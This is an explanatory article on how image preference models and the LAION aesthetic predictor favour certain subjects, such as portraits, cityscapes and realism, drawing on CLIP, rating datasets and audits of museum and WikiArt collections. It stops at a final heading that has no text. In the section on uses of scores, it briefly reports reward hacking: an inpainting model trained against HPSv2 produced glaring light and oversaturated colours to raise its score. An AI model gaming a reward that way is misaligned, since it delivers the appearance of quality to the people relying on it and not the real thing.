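# How image preference models favour particular subjects and popular styles

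## What is an image preference model, and what does it mean for one to favour a subject or a style?

An image preference model is a neural network that takes a picture and the text prompt it is meant to match, and returns a number estimating how much people would like the result. A simpler model, the aesthetic predictor, takes only the picture and estimates the rating a viewer would give it, say from 1 to 10. Both are called scorers here. Scorers now influence image generators, the programs that turn written prompts into pictures, at every stage from selecting training data to choosing which output a user sees.

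Part of a preference model's score reflects how well the picture is made. Another part can come from the picture's subject, so that a young woman's face scores higher than a hammer, or from its style, so that a glossy digital painting scores higher than a plain snapshot. These two components are the subject prior and the style prior. Defining them precisely requires explaining what the model takes as input and how it learns.

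### CLIP embeddings

Most widely used scorers start from CLIP, a network that OpenAI released in 2021. Radford, Kim and colleagues trained it on 400 million captioned images from the internet (*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, 2021). CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, which each turn their input into a list of numbers called an embedding. During training, the researchers took a batch of N images with their N captions and measured the cosine similarity between every image's embedding and every caption's. Cosine similarity is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The researchers then adjusted both encoders to raise the similarity of the N true pairs and lower that of the N² − N false ones.

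A CLIP embedding therefore holds whatever helps to distinguish one caption's picture from another's. Captions mostly name things, but they also mention style ("oil painting", "black and white"), so the embedding mixes content and style. *StyleDecoupler* (2026) tries to subtract the content using a second network whose features carry little besides content. According to *Does CLIP perceive art the same way we do?* (2025), objects and scenes weigh more heavily in the embedding than brushwork or palette.

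*StyleComposer* (2026) measured how entangled subject and style are in CLIP embeddings. It rotated the hues of five scenes in 23 ways each, leaving content and layout unchanged, and recorded the direction in which the embedding moved. If the embedding represented colour separately from content, the average direction would be nearly the same in every scene, with a similarity near 1. The measured similarity was 0.24, and 0.37 for changes of texture. Five scenes and one small CLIP variant are limited evidence, but the result fits the way CLIP learns. A scorer that uses a CLIP embedding has no separate measure of appealing colours, so its response to colours also depends on what is coloured.

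### Aesthetic predictors

The best-known aesthetic predictor is the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor of August 2022, the LAION predictor for short. LAION is a non-profit that publishes open datasets, among them LAION-5B, a list of more than five billion images with captions. Schuhmann built the predictor to find the attractive images in that collection (*LAION-Aesthetics*, 2022). He trained it on people's answers to the question "How much do you like this image on a scale from 1 to 10?", or a similar one. The ratings covered about 250,000 photographs from an online photography contest (the AVA dataset), AI-generated images (176,000 ratings from Simulacra Aesthetic Captions), and 15,000 logos.

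Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, counted 255,530, 146,372 and 26,730 images in the published files. Their count for the AI-generated set differs from the earlier figure mostly because that figure counts ratings, and some images received more than one. The counts for the logos also differ, but not because of the units.

The predictor itself is about as simple as a trained model can be:

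*score = w · e + b*

Here *e* is the image's CLIP embedding, *w* a fixed list of weights and *b* a constant. Schuhmann also tried more elaborate networks, some with slightly lower error, but kept the linear one because its ranking of LAION-5B looked best to him. In a linear model, each direction in the embedding has a fixed effect on the score. If the direction that separates landscapes from other pictures raises the score, a landscape gets that increase whether it is well or badly photographed.

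### Preference models

Preference models learn from choices. A person sees two or more images made for the same prompt and picks or ranks them. Write *s(p, x)* for the score of image *x* under prompt *p*. In the standard set-up the model's estimate that people prefer image 1 to image 2 is

*P = 1 / (1 + e^−(s(p, x₁) − s(p, x₂)))*

and training adjusts the network until the recorded choices come out as probable as possible. Equal scores mean even odds. A lead of 0.5 means 62 per cent, and a lead of 2 means 88 per cent. Five models of this kind recur in the literature:

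- ImageReward (April 2023): Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *ImageReward*, built it on BLIP, another network for images and text, and trained it on 136,892 comparisons. Hired annotators ranked sets of images for 8,878 prompts written by real users.
- PickScore (May 2023): Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023), in *Pick-a-Pic*, fine-tuned a large CLIP model on 583,747 choices by 4,375 users of a web app, who typed their own prompts and clicked on the better of two results or declared a tie.
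- HPSv2 (June 2023): Wu, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Human Preference Score v2*, also fine-tuned CLIP, on 798,090 choices from a team of 57 contractors. They first had ChatGPT strip style words and artists' names from users' prompts. Some audits use a later release, HPSv2.1.
- MPS (May 2024): Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Multi-dimensional Human Preference for Text-to-Image Generation*, added a cross-attention layer to CLIP, which lets the image features attend to particular words of the prompt. Annotators rated both images in 918,315 pairs from 1 to 5 on aesthetics, detail, match with the prompt and overall impression, and the team converted the ratings into wins, losses and ties.
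- HPSv3 (August 2025): Ma, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *HPSv3*, replaced CLIP with Qwen2-VL, a language model that also reads images, and trained on 1.17 million comparisons that include high-quality real photographs. The model outputs a mean and a spread instead of a single value, so that it can register doubt about close calls.

The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding the same amount to every image's score for a given prompt would not change training. Each scorer settles on its own scale, and a single score means nothing by itself. For one generated face, *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett, 2026) reports 0.79 from ImageReward, 20.52 from PickScore, 0.30 from HPSv2.1 and 9.23 from MPS.

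The formula also shows a difference between the two kinds of scorer. An aesthetic predictor puts hammers and portraits on one scale from the start, whereas a preference model is mostly given hammers paired with hammers and portraits with portraits, because both images in a pair answer the same prompt. The two images differ in whatever the prompt left open, such as the age of the person, the light or the medium. Most short prompts leave much of this open, which makes them underspecified.

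These raters judged "preference" by different criteria. Mannering and colleagues compared the instructions and found that the app behind PickScore asked users for the image they personally preferred, while ImageReward's annotators ranked images by match with the prompt, fidelity and harmlessness. Under HPSv2's guidelines, a clearly more attractive and cleaner image should beat one that fits the prompt better.

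How well a preference model predicts people's choices can depend heavily on the images being compared. Kirstain and colleagues found that PickScore was 70.5 per cent accurate on their test set, where random guessing scores 56.8 per cent because of how they count ties. Human annotators scored 68.0 per cent, but they were friends and colleagues of the researchers, guessing what strangers had chosen. The LAION predictor did no better than chance on that set. It did much better on the HPSv2 test set, where the generators differ widely in quality and the choices are often easier. There, Wu and colleagues measured its accuracy at 76.8 per cent and HPSv2's at 83.3 per cent, while two individual people agreed with each other 78.1 per cent of the time.

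### What the scores are for

*Bias at the End of the Score* (Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues, 2026) surveys how developers use scorers, and the uses fall into four categories.

An early use of these models was to filter training data. Schuhmann ran the LAION predictor over the 2.37 billion LAION-5B images with English captions and published those that scored above various thresholds as the LAION-Aesthetics subsets. About 1.2 billion images scored 4.5 or higher, 600 million scored 5 or higher, and 625,000, roughly one in 3,800, scored 6.5 or higher. The 5+ subset became training data for the first version of Stable Diffusion, a widely copied open image generator.

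Researchers also use scorers to rank image generators. Wu and colleagues published a benchmark that ranks generators by their average HPSv2 score on images made from 3,200 prompts, 800 each for animation, concept art, painting and photography. There was a strong case for using scorers instead of FID, the usual measure at the time, which compares the statistics of a batch of generated images with those of real photographs and ignores the prompt. When Kirstain and colleagues ranked nine generators, PickScore's ranking had a correlation of 0.917 with that of human judges, while FID's had a correlation of −0.900.

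In the remaining two uses, the score directly affects the pictures produced and is called a reward. The first use is training the generator. A diffusion generator starts from random noise and removes it step by step, over forty steps in the experiments of Xu and colleagues. Their method, ReFL, stops at a random point in the last ten steps, predicts the finished image from there, scores that prediction with ImageReward and adjusts the generator's weights to raise the score. The second use leaves the generator unchanged and works on individual outputs. A developer can generate many images and keep the one with the highest score, or adjust the initial noise until the reward rises. In tests by Kirstain and colleagues, raters preferred the image PickScore selected to the generator's ordinary output 71.4 per cent of the time.

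Optimisation can also exploit the scorer's flaws. If HPSv2 gives extra points for bright light, a generator can raise its reward by adding light without making better images, which is called reward hacking. *Follow-Your-Preference* (2025) reports that BrushNet, a model for inpainting (filling a masked area of a picture), produced glaring light, excessive detail and unnaturally vivid colours after training with HPSv2 as the reward.

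### Taking a score apart

A simple sum helps to say what "favouring a subject" means:

*score = quality + subject term + style term + fit to the prompt*

Quality is how well the picture is made, given its subject and style, including its focus, exposure, composition and whether hands have five fingers. The subject term, or subject prior, is what the scorer adds or subtracts because of what is depicted, regardless of how well the picture is made. The style term is the same adjustment for the manner of depiction, and it counts as a style prior when the prompt did not ask for that manner. Art catalogues make the same distinction between subject and style. In WikiArt, an online art encyclopedia that Taylor and colleagues used, genre is what a work shows (a landscape, a portrait) and style is its form (realism, cubism). Fit is the credit for showing what the prompt requested. It is always zero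 for an aesthetic predictor, which is not given a prompt.

Take two pictures and an aesthetic predictor on the 1-to-10 scale. All the numbers are invented.

| | Mediocre portrait of a young woman | Excellent photograph of a spanner |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 4.0 | 5.5 |
| Subject term | +1.4 | −0.8 |
| Style term | +0.3 | +0.1 |
| Fit to the prompt | 0 | 0 |
| Score | 5.7 | 4.8 |

The spanner picture is 1.5 points better as a photograph, but its score is 0.9 points lower than the portrait's. A filter with a cutoff of 5 would keep the portrait and discard the spanner.

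A preference model also scores how well each picture fits the prompt, so a subject prior of the same size can go unnoticed when the prompt is specific but decide the winner when it is underspecified. Suppose the model uses the same terms as before and the prompt is "a steel spanner on a workbench". If fit adds 1.0 to the spanner's score and takes 3.0 from the portrait's, the spanner wins by 5.8 to 2.7. If the prompt is instead "a poster for a repair shop", which either picture could serve, and both gain 0.5, the portrait is ahead again, 6.2 to 5.3.

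A scorer outputs one number and doesn't compute these terms. The sum is a way to analyse what affected that number. The terms don't always add up neatly, because the effect of a colour change on a CLIP embedding varies with the scene. Subject and style are also correlated in real collections, since realist painters produced many portraits and landscapes. A high average score for portraits is therefore weak evidence that a scorer favours the subject, because the portraits may be better made or may score well for their realism.

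Researchers get around this by keeping most of the picture the same. Abdel Magid and colleagues score sets of matched images that differ mainly in the race or gender of the person shown. Mannering and colleagues edit one facial attribute at a time and give every version the same caption, "a photo of a face", so that the prompt favours none of them. People who build scorers sometimes correct for subject by hand. When Ma and colleagues used an aesthetic predictor to gather photographs for HPSv3's training data, they observed that categories such as products "inherently have lower aesthetic scores", so they took the top tenth of each category instead of applying one threshold to all. This is an example of a subject prior, though their remark leaves open whether product photographs are less appealing or only score lower.

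A higher score is not evidence of a prior when the prompt asked for the feature that earned it. If a user types "anime girl with a sword" and the anime picture beats the photograph, the scorer is working correctly. Better evidence comes from cases where the image that fits the prompt less well scores higher. *Position* (2025) took photographs with deliberately unpretty traits, wrote prompts that asked for those traits, and compared each photograph with a clean generated image that lacked them. HPSv3 gave the clean images significantly higher scores, so something outweighed fit to the prompt. That could have been quality, because blur and murk are usually faults. *Position* argues that these traits were more likely to be choices than accidents, because the photographs came from a platform for skilled photographers. Whether blur is a matter of quality or style therefore varies from picture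 to picture, and can't be determined from the pixels alone.

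## Which pictures does the LAION aesthetic predictor score highest?

The LAION predictor gives its highest scores to recognisable pictures of cities, landscapes and people, and much lower scores to abstract art and photographs of objects. Most of the evidence comes from an audit of three image collections by Taylor and colleagues. One was the LAION-Aesthetics subset of about 1.2 billion web images already scored at 4.5 or higher. The researchers ran the predictor themselves on the other two: 249,351 public-domain images from the Metropolitan Museum of Art, whose holdings span more than 5,000 years, and 81,444 images from WikiArt, mostly by western artists of the mid-1800s to mid-1900s. They added WikiArt because the museum set has only 865 images of modern and contemporary art.

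Most of their comparisons are between images that score at least 6.5 and images that score less. Developers often fine-tune generators on the 6.5+ subset, and some researchers measure a generator's quality by the percentage of its pictures that reach 6.5. In *Exploring the training data behind Stable Diffusion*, Willison described his search engine for the 6+ subset, which had 12,096,835 entries. The number of images that reach 6.5 is only about 5 per cent of that. With a cutoff this high, a small difference in typical score between two kinds of picture can cause a large difference in how many pass.

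### What the captions mention

The LAION-Aesthetics subsets contain no image files. Each entry is a web address with a score and a caption, which LAION took from the image's alternative text, the description that a website can attach to a picture in its code. Taylor and colleagues searched the captions for words that name identity groups, and calculated the pointwise mutual information (PMI) between each word and the 6.5+ subset:

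*PMI = log [ P(word, subset) / (P(word) × P(subset)) ]*

P(word) is the share of all captions that contain the word, P(subset) is the share of all images that score 6.5 or more, and P(word, subset) is the share that meet both conditions. If the word and the score were unrelated, the top and bottom of the fraction would be equal and PMI would be 0. Dividing both by P(subset) gives a version that is easier to interpret:

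*PMI = log [ share of 6.5+ captions with the word / share of all captions with the word ]*

Suppose a word appears in 1 per cent of all captions and in 2 per cent of those in the 6.5+ subset. The ratio is 2, so the PMI is 1 if the logarithm has base 2. "All captions" covers only images that scored at least 4.5, so the measure compares very high scores with moderate ones.

"Woman" and "women", which the researchers searched for together, had the highest PMI of all the terms they tried. Captions that mention Hindus, Buddhists or Christians were also more common in the 6.5+ subset than chance would predict, while captions that mention men, LGBTQ+ people, Jews or Muslims were less common.

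These measures are relative, and the absolute numbers are small. Captions containing "woman" or "women" are overrepresented in the 6.5+ subset, but they account for only 15,706 of its roughly 625,000 images, or 2.5 per cent. That is still more than any other term in the search, and some terms hardly occur: "gay" appears in 102 captions, "lesbian" in 20, "transgender" in 9, "bisexual" in 2 and "non-binary" in none.

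Captions are also a poor guide to what a picture shows. The search terms for "white" and for "Latino" and its variants both had a PMI of −0.95, so they occur at 52 per cent of the expected rate if the logarithm has base 2, or 39 per cent if it is natural. "White" appears in 9,617 of the 6.5+ captions and the Latino terms in 26. Given these figures, "white" must appear in 3 to 4 per cent of the captions in the whole 4.5+ set, which is at least 35 million. Most of those captions are presumably about white dresses, white walls and white backgrounds, so the low PMI is weak evidence of how the predictor scores white people. Other terms probably have the same problem. A search for "African" can also find African elephants, and a search for "Buddhist" can find temples, which might score well as landscapes or architecture.

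Captions omit people's race more often than they state it, and they omit some races more often than others. Captions that mention Asian or African communities were more likely to be in the 6.5+ subset than captions that mention Caucasian or European ones. Taylor and colleagues suggest that the predictor may score pictures of Asian and African people higher, or that captions may leave out race when the people pictured are white, because whiteness is the default in English-language captions. The caption counts fit both explanations.

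Many captions don't mention the person in the picture, or use words that the search would miss, such as "bride", "girl" or an actress's name. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) argue that alternative text is not informative enough for this kind of audit, so they examined the pictures instead. They ran a person detector over 375.7 million images in LAION-400M, an earlier and smaller LAION collection, and found people large enough to label in 107.5 million of them, or 29 per cent. In a subset where 2.5 per cent of captions contain "woman" or "women", the share of pictures showing women could therefore be several times higher. Even captions that people write carefully by hand can mislead. *Understanding and Evaluating Racial Biases in Image Captioning*, a 2021 paper, compared gender labels taken from such captions with labels that people gave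 after looking at the images, and found that the two differed.

How often a word appears also depends on where the captions come from. The 25 most common websites, mainly online shops, stock-photo agencies and web hosts, supply about 36 per cent of the 4.5+ set. In the 6.5+ subset the top 25 supply about 52 per cent, and many of them are sites where independent artists and photographers show or sell their work, such as DeviantArt, Redbubble, SmugMug and 500px. If artists write "portrait of a woman" more often than shops do, the word "woman" will be more common in the 6.5+ subset even if the sex of the person shown has no effect on the predictor's scores.

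A better test would label the images themselves. Girrbach and colleagues trained a classifier on examples where three vision-language models had agreed about a person's apparent gender, then had two people check 648 images. The classifier never confused men with women. Race was harder because the two people often disagreed, with an agreement of 0.65 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Labelling the 6.5+ subset the same way could show how many of its pictures contain women, but it would give a less certain answer about race.

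Taylor and colleagues examined 97 images, choosing up to five at random from each half-point band of scores in each of the three collections. Of the 27 that scored 6.5 or more, 11 showed landscapes or nature, 9 cities and 7 people. People were far more common in the middle of the range, where they were the subject of 20 of the 30 images that scored between 5.5 and 6.5. Half of the 40 images that scored below 5.5 showed inanimate objects. The sample is small, and most of the 27 top-scoring images came from the art collections, but nothing in it suggests that pictures of women dominate the top scores.

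### The museum collection

The Metropolitan Museum's records list each image's medium, artist and department, so identifying these doesn't depend on website captions. Only 177 of the 249,351 images scored 6.5 or higher, about one in 1,400. They comprise 72 oil paintings, 60 Japanese woodblock prints, 26 watercolours, 15 photographs, 2 drawings, a piece of stained glass and a tempera painting. Taylor and colleagues inspected them and found that most were realistic landscapes or portraits. Katsushika Hokusai (32 images) and Utagawa Hiroshige (23), 19th-century Japanese printmakers known for their landscapes, made almost a third of them. The American landscape painter William Trost Richards follows with six, then two artist entries for portrait photographers with four each.

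No image from the museum's departments of Egyptian, Islamic, Ancient West Asian, or Greek and Roman art reached 6.5, and neither did any from the department that covers Africa, the ancient Americas and Oceania. Five departments (Asian Art, Photographs, European Paintings, the American Wing, and Drawings and Prints) hold 45 per cent of the images but 97 per cent of those that score 6 or more. Taylor and colleagues describe this as an "imperial gaze", meaning that the predictor scores art by white, western tastes.

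Much of the gap between cultures could be a gap between flat pictures and photographs of objects, as Taylor and colleagues partly acknowledge. Many of the low-scoring departments consist largely of objects, such as pots, statues and jewellery, and western objects score low as well. European Sculpture and Decorative Arts has a median score of 4.72, and only one of its 37,709 images scores above 6.5. The median for Africa, the ancient Americas and Oceania is 4.71. Greek and Roman art, which western museums have traditionally prized, has the lowest median of all, at 4.29. Comparing only flat works, such as Persian miniatures and European paintings of similar subjects, would help to separate the effect of culture from that of medium. Whatever the cause, a developer who filtered at 6.5 would lose all the African and Islamic art.

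### WikiArt

Paintings make up much of WikiArt, which reduces the problem of objects, and the site labels works by both genre and style. The table below shows some of the audit's results, with percentages calculated from the audit's counts.

| | Images | Median score | Share scoring 6+ | Share scoring 6.5+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Genre** | | | | |
| Cityscape | 4,602 | 5.97 | 46.7% | 11.7% |
| Portrait | 14,112 | 5.90 | 39.8% | 4.9% |
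| Landscape | 13,358 | 5.87 | 34.7% | 3.8% |
| Nude painting | 1,923 | 5.45 | 6.1% | 0.2% |
| Illustration | 1,902 | 5.36 | 7.4% | 0.6% |
| Abstract painting | 4,968 | 4.94 | 0% | 0% |
| **Style** | | | | |
| Impressionism | 13,060 | 5.89 | 37.5% | 4.9% |
| Realism | 10,733 | 5.87 | 38.7% | 5.9% |
| Cubism | 2,235 | 5.50 | 9.4% | 0.5% |
| Pop Art | 1,483 | 5.05 | 2.2% | 0.1% |
| **Artist** | | | | |
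| Edouard Cortès | 214 | 7.09 | 100% | 97.2% |
| Antoine Blanchard | 170 | 6.94 | 100% | 98.8% |
| Pablo Picasso | 762 | 5.51 | 8.5% | 0.1% |
| Andy Warhol | 107 | 5.22 | 5.6% | 0% |
| Salvador Dalí | 479 | 5.17 | 4.2% | 0% |

Cityscapes, portraits and landscapes make up 39 per cent of WikiArt and 73 per cent of the images that score 6.5 or higher. The artists' scores have little to do with their importance in art history. Cortès and Blanchard, two French painters of city scenes, are much less influential than Picasso, but almost everything they painted reaches 6.5, while only one of Picasso's 762 works does.

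The preference looks stronger at higher cutoffs. The median illustration scores about half a point less than the median portrait, but portraits are about five times as likely as illustrations to pass a cutoff of 6, and more than eight times as likely to pass 6.5. LAION used a much more lenient cutoff of 5 for the subset that went into the first Stable Diffusion. The medians show that at least half of the illustrations, nudes, Cubist works and Pop Art would pass it, as would nearly half of the abstract paintings.

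Two painters may also be responsible for the cityscapes' large lead at 6.5. WikiArt has 539 cityscapes above that score, and Cortès and Blanchard have 376 images above it. If all of their pictures are labelled as cityscapes, only 3.9 per cent of the other 4,218 cityscapes score above 6.5, about the same as landscapes and less than portraits. At a cutoff of 6, cityscapes still lead without the two painters, at 41.9 per cent. The predictor probably does favour city scenes somewhat, but the 11.7 per cent of cityscapes above 6.5 mostly reflects how much it favours these two painters.

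### Subject, style and medium

Subject and style are linked in WikiArt, as Taylor and colleagues note, so its average scores can't show how much each contributes to a high score. Picasso and Cortès differ in both, and in much else. Comparing styles within one subject, such as Realist and Cubist landscapes, would isolate style better. WikiArt's labels make this possible, but the audit's tables report genre and style separately.

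Only 3 of 1,923 nude paintings reach 6.5, compared with 693 of 14,112 portraits. This is the best hint in these data that the subject matters, or at least that a recognisable human figure is not enough for a high score. Taylor and colleagues argue from the caption results that the predictor reinforces the "male gaze", the tradition of depicting women to please a male viewer. Nudes are among the standard examples of that tradition, so they should score well if the predictor favoured it in general. Their low scores may have another cause, such as a larger share of modern styles, so they don't settle the question. But the argument for a male gaze relies mainly on the captions, which are the audit's weakest evidence.

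The preference for realism is better supported, though "realism" needs a broad definition. Taylor and colleagues suggest that the predictor is better described as a measure of photorealism, but their own figures don't fit that description well. Impressionist paintings, with their visible brushwork, have a slightly higher median than Realist ones. Hokusai's and Hiroshige's prints use outlines and flat areas of colour, and don't look like photographs. Within the museum, photographs have a median of 5.40, below the 5.73 of European paintings. The high scorers share a conventional depiction of recognisable places and people. Dalí complicates this pattern, because he often painted impossible scenes in a realistic technique, yet his median is below Picasso's. Strange subject matter may have lowered his scores, although the audit doesn't separate his paintings from his drawings and prints.

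The LAION predictor favours realism and scores illustration low, with only 11 of WikiArt's 1,902 illustrations reaching 6.5. The predictor is therefore a counterexample to the common claim that scorers in general favour digital art and illustration. Its preferences can't be assumed to match those of PickScore, HPSv2 or any other scorer.

However, WikiArt's illustrations are an imperfect test of how the predictor scores digital art. Most of the artists worked before 1950, so the category is closer to book illustration than to the polished fantasy scenes that people now share online. None of the audit's three collections has a style label for digital painting. The predictor may score contemporary digital painting higher than older illustration, because DeviantArt and Redbubble, where many digital artists post their work, are among the 25 most common sources of images in the 6.5+ subset.

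## How does a scorer learn to favour a subject?

A scorer can learn to favour a subject because its raters like that subject, but the way a developer turns their ratings into a formula also matters. The LAION predictor is a linear model, so it adds the same bonus for a subject to good and bad pictures. It also learned from averages of many ratings, which favour subjects that few people dislike. PickScore, ImageReward and HPSv2 learned from choices between images for the same prompt, which can teach a model to prefer certain details that the prompt left open.

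### A fixed bonus in a linear model

In the LAION predictor's formula, *s = w · f(x) + b*, *f(x)* is the CLIP embedding of image *x*. Take a landscape and a portrait that are equally well made, and call the difference between their embeddings *d*, so that *f*(portrait) = *f*(landscape) + *d*. The portrait's score is then

*s(portrait) = w · (f(landscape) + d) + b = s(landscape) + w · d*

The bonus *w · d* doesn't depend on how good the landscape was. If the bonus is 0.8, moving by *d* raises a score of 4 to 4.8 and a score of 6 to 6.8.

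The formula is exact for this predictor, although its code looks more complicated. The version in IQA-PyTorch's *Source code for pyiqa.archs.laion_aes_arch* passes the embedding through five layers, each of which multiplies its input by a table of weights and adds constants. Most neural networks have a non-linear step between layers, often a ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. This code disables the ReLUs, so the five layers are purely linear and can be combined into a single list of weights and a single constant.

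A model with ReLUs could learn to reward soft focus in a portrait and penalise it in a photograph of a machine. The linear model can do this only if the embedding already has a separate direction for soft-focus portraits. It may have one, since CLIP mixes subject and style. This mixing also makes *d*, and therefore the size of the bonus, vary somewhat between pairs of pictures. The code also scales every embedding to length 1, which limits a picture's total bonus because a larger component in one direction leaves less length for the others.

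Raters don't have to like portraits for *w · d* to be positive. Suppose they judge only how well a picture is made, but the portraits in the training data happen to be better made, by δ points on average. The embedding gives the model a noisy reading of each picture's quality. Let ρ be the share of the variation in that reading, among pictures of one subject, that comes from real differences in quality. The weights with the smallest squared error multiply the reading by ρ, which accounts for ρδ of the gap between portraits and other pictures. The subject has to account for the rest:

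*bonus for a portrait = (1 − ρ) δ*

If portraits are one point better on average and ρ is 0.6, every portrait gets 0.4 points for being a portrait. The model uses the subject as a clue to quality it can't detect directly. This makes its predictions more accurate on average, but bad portraits get the 0.4 points too.

### What an average hides

Suppose ten people rate a landscape and an abstract painting. All ten give the landscape a 7. Five give the abstract painting a 9 and five give it a 3, so its mean is 6. If the cutoff is a mean of 6.5, only the landscape passes, though half the raters prefer the abstract painting.

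The usual training method gives this result even if nobody computes the means in advance. It reduces the squared gap between the model's score *s* and each rating *r*, and the average of these squares has two parts:

*mean of (r − s)² = variance of the ratings + (mean rating − s)²*

Training can change only *s*, so it moves *s* towards the mean rating. The variance, which measures how much the raters disagree, has no effect on the score.

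Averaging doesn't always penalise a divisive picture. If the five people who disliked the abstract painting had given it 5 instead of 3, its mean would have been 7, the same as the landscape's. But strong dislike is hard to offset on a scale that stops at 10. If half the raters give a picture 3, its mean can't exceed 6.5, even if everyone else gives it 10. Ranking the two pictures by the share of raters who gave them at least 8 would have put the abstract painting first, because half the raters scored it that high and none scored the landscape that high.

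### The ratings behind the LAION predictor

The predictor's training data come from three datasets that differ in their images, raters and rating methods. The figures are from Taylor and colleagues, who traced the predictor's history through published files, web pages and a video by its creator.

| | AVA | Simulacra Aesthetic Captions | LAION-Logos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | Contest photographs | AI-generated images | Logos from LAION-5B |
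| Images | 255,530 | 146,372 | 26,730 |
| Share of all training images | 60% | 34% | 6% |
| Mean ratings per image | 210.1 | 1.2 | 1.48 |
| Raters | Members of a photography site | 294 AI enthusiasts | 18 AI enthusiasts |
| Type of rating | Relative to a contest theme | Absolute | Absolute |

AVA's photographs and votes date from 2002 to 2012 and come from dpchallenge.com, an English-language site that runs photography contests. Each contest has a theme, such as skyscapes, and members judge a photograph as an entry on that theme, so a 6 in one contest doesn't mean the same as a 6 in another. The LAION predictor was trained without the themes, so it learns any difference between themes as a difference between pictures. Murray and colleagues, who compiled AVA, found that photographs in contests with negative themes, such as fear, tended to get lower scores. A linear model trained on those scores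 can learn to subtract points for frightening or gloomy subjects, even if the photographs were good entries.

Subtracting each contest's average before training would have prevented this. It would also have removed any real differences in quality between contests, so the correction would have raised the scores of themes that attracted weak photographs.

Averaging the votes also discards how much people disagreed about a photograph. AVA records the full distribution of votes for each photograph, and Murray and colleagues found that the ones people disagreed about most tended to be unconventional, for example in their technique. The LAION predictor learned only from the means, and its documentation, *CLIP+MLP Aesthetic Score Predictor*, describes the output as how much people like an image "on average".

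A much smaller group of people rated the AI-generated images. John David Pressman, then a researcher at Stability AI, shared a bot in AI-art communities on the chat platform Discord, where volunteers could generate images and rate them. Writing as JD-P in *Simulacra Aesthetic Captions Bot*, he said the aim was to train models that guide generators towards images people prefer. Biderman's *Simulacra Aesthetic Captions* reports more than 40,000 user-submitted prompts, so the subjects also reflect the users' interests. Pressman warned in the dataset's documentation that most participants were probably from the United States and Europe, and that their tastes would lean towards science, fantasy and the esoteric.

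The 50 most active volunteers supplied 87.4 per cent of these ratings. During training, an image with one rating counted as much as a photograph with 200. If the 50 volunteers' ratings are spread over the images in the same way as everyone else's, they determined the target scores of about 30 per cent of all training images.

Most of these images have only one rating, but the model still averages ratings across similar images, because it gives similar scores to similar embeddings. If one volunteer gives an abstract image 9 and another gives a very similar one 3, the best linear fit will put both near 6.

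Schuhmann had trained a first version on 5,000 of these ratings, and expanded the data because he found its results encouraging. He chose how to combine the datasets by eye, as he had chosen the linear model. In the video he explained that including each dataset once suited his "subjective taste". Taylor and colleagues conclude that the predictor was designed to one man's taste. That is a fair description of how he chose among the few models he had trained, but those models learned their weights from other people's ratings.

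Taylor and colleagues also suggest that the predictor may favour photorealism because most of its training images are photographs. But the model would learn this preference only if the photographs had higher ratings than the other images, however many there were. They may well have, because the image generators of 2022 often produced malformed pictures. Comparing the mean ratings in the three datasets would be a simple test.

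Schuhmann said the raters were asked how much they liked an image. They could answer this without setting the subject aside. Offerman (2023), in *Aesthetics in Visual Training Datasets*, tested this question on crowd workers and found no significant difference between how much people liked an image overall and how much they liked its content, as one would expect if people don't separate the two. But the samples were small and every picture showed buildings, so the experiment could have missed a real difference. Offerman also tried instructions based on research into aesthetics, which did no better than LAION's question, and asking people to rank the images, which did worse.

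Replacing CLIP with a larger version doesn't change these ratings. In *COLLABORATION BETWEEN LAION AND THE STABLE HORDE*, Thoukydidis and hlky described a predictor that hlky retrained with a larger CLIP on the same three datasets. They called the datasets "limited" and planned to collect more ratings from users of the Stable Horde, a crowdsourced image-generation service.

### Choices between images for one prompt

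Preference models use the Bradley-Terry model, which gives every competitor a positive strength π and sets the probability that competitor 1 beats competitor 2 to

*P = π₁ / (π₁ + π₂)*

For images, the strength is *e* raised to the power of the score, which gives the same formula as the one for preference models in the first section. Now split the score into a part *c(p)* that depends only on the prompt and a part *h(p, x)* that also depends on the image:

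*s(p, x) = c(p) + h(p, x)*

Both images have the same prompt, so the factor *e^c(p)* appears in every term and cancels:

*P = e^(c + h₁) / (e^(c + h₁) + e^(c + h₂)) = e^h₁ / (e^h₁ + e^h₂)*

A scorer can't learn to favour a subject from comparisons in which both images show the subject the prompt asks for. If the prompt is "a hammer" and both images show a hammer, people's choices contain no information about whether hammers deserve high or low scores. The same is true of "a portrait of a young woman" when both images show one.

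Details that the prompt leaves open don't cancel. Suppose the prompt is "a person reading in a café" and one image shows a young woman while the other shows an old man. If the images are equally good and people choose the young woman 60 per cent of the time, the model fits their choices best when her score is higher by

*ln(0.6 / 0.4) = 0.41*

At 70 per cent the difference would be 0.85. The model has then correctly learned a subject prior from the choices it was given.

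Such a bonus can also affect prompts that do specify the subject. PickScore's formula, from Kirstain and colleagues, is

*s(p, x) = T · t(p) · f(x)*

where *t(p)* is the text embedding, *f(x)* the image embedding and *T* a single number that sets the scale. Let *m* be the average text embedding over all prompts, and write *t(p) = m + r(p)*. Then

*s(p, x) = T m · f(x) + T r(p) · f(x)*

The first term doesn't depend on the prompt. It has the same form as the LAION predictor, with *T m* in place of *w*, so a preference that holds across many prompts can become a fixed bonus in this term. If the model learned to favour young faces from prompts about people in cafés, it may add some of that bonus to a young face under the prompt "an old fisherman". The second term should lower the young face's score, because the face doesn't fit the prompt. The two terms can therefore conflict, and finding out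 which is larger takes an experiment.

Because *c(p)* cancels in training, scores are also hard to compare across prompts. If portraits average 21 on PickScore and hammers average 20, the model may favour portraits, or *c(p)* may simply be one point higher for prompts that ask for them. Training does not distinguish between these explanations. Some of the offset probably comes from the original CLIP model, since Kirstain and colleagues trained PickScore for only 4,000 steps of 128 examples, which is less than one pass through their data.

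They also tried in-batch negatives, which use other examples in the same batch as extra wrong answers. The scorer then usually has to compare a picture of a hammer, for example, with pictures of different subjects made for other prompts. This made the scorer less accurate, and they left it out.

The offset does not change the ranking when researchers compare generators by their average score on the same prompts, because it shifts every generator's average equally. It does matter when they compare averages between different groups of prompts, such as HPSv2's style categories, or apply one cutoff to images with different captions.

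### Prompts and raters in the preference datasets

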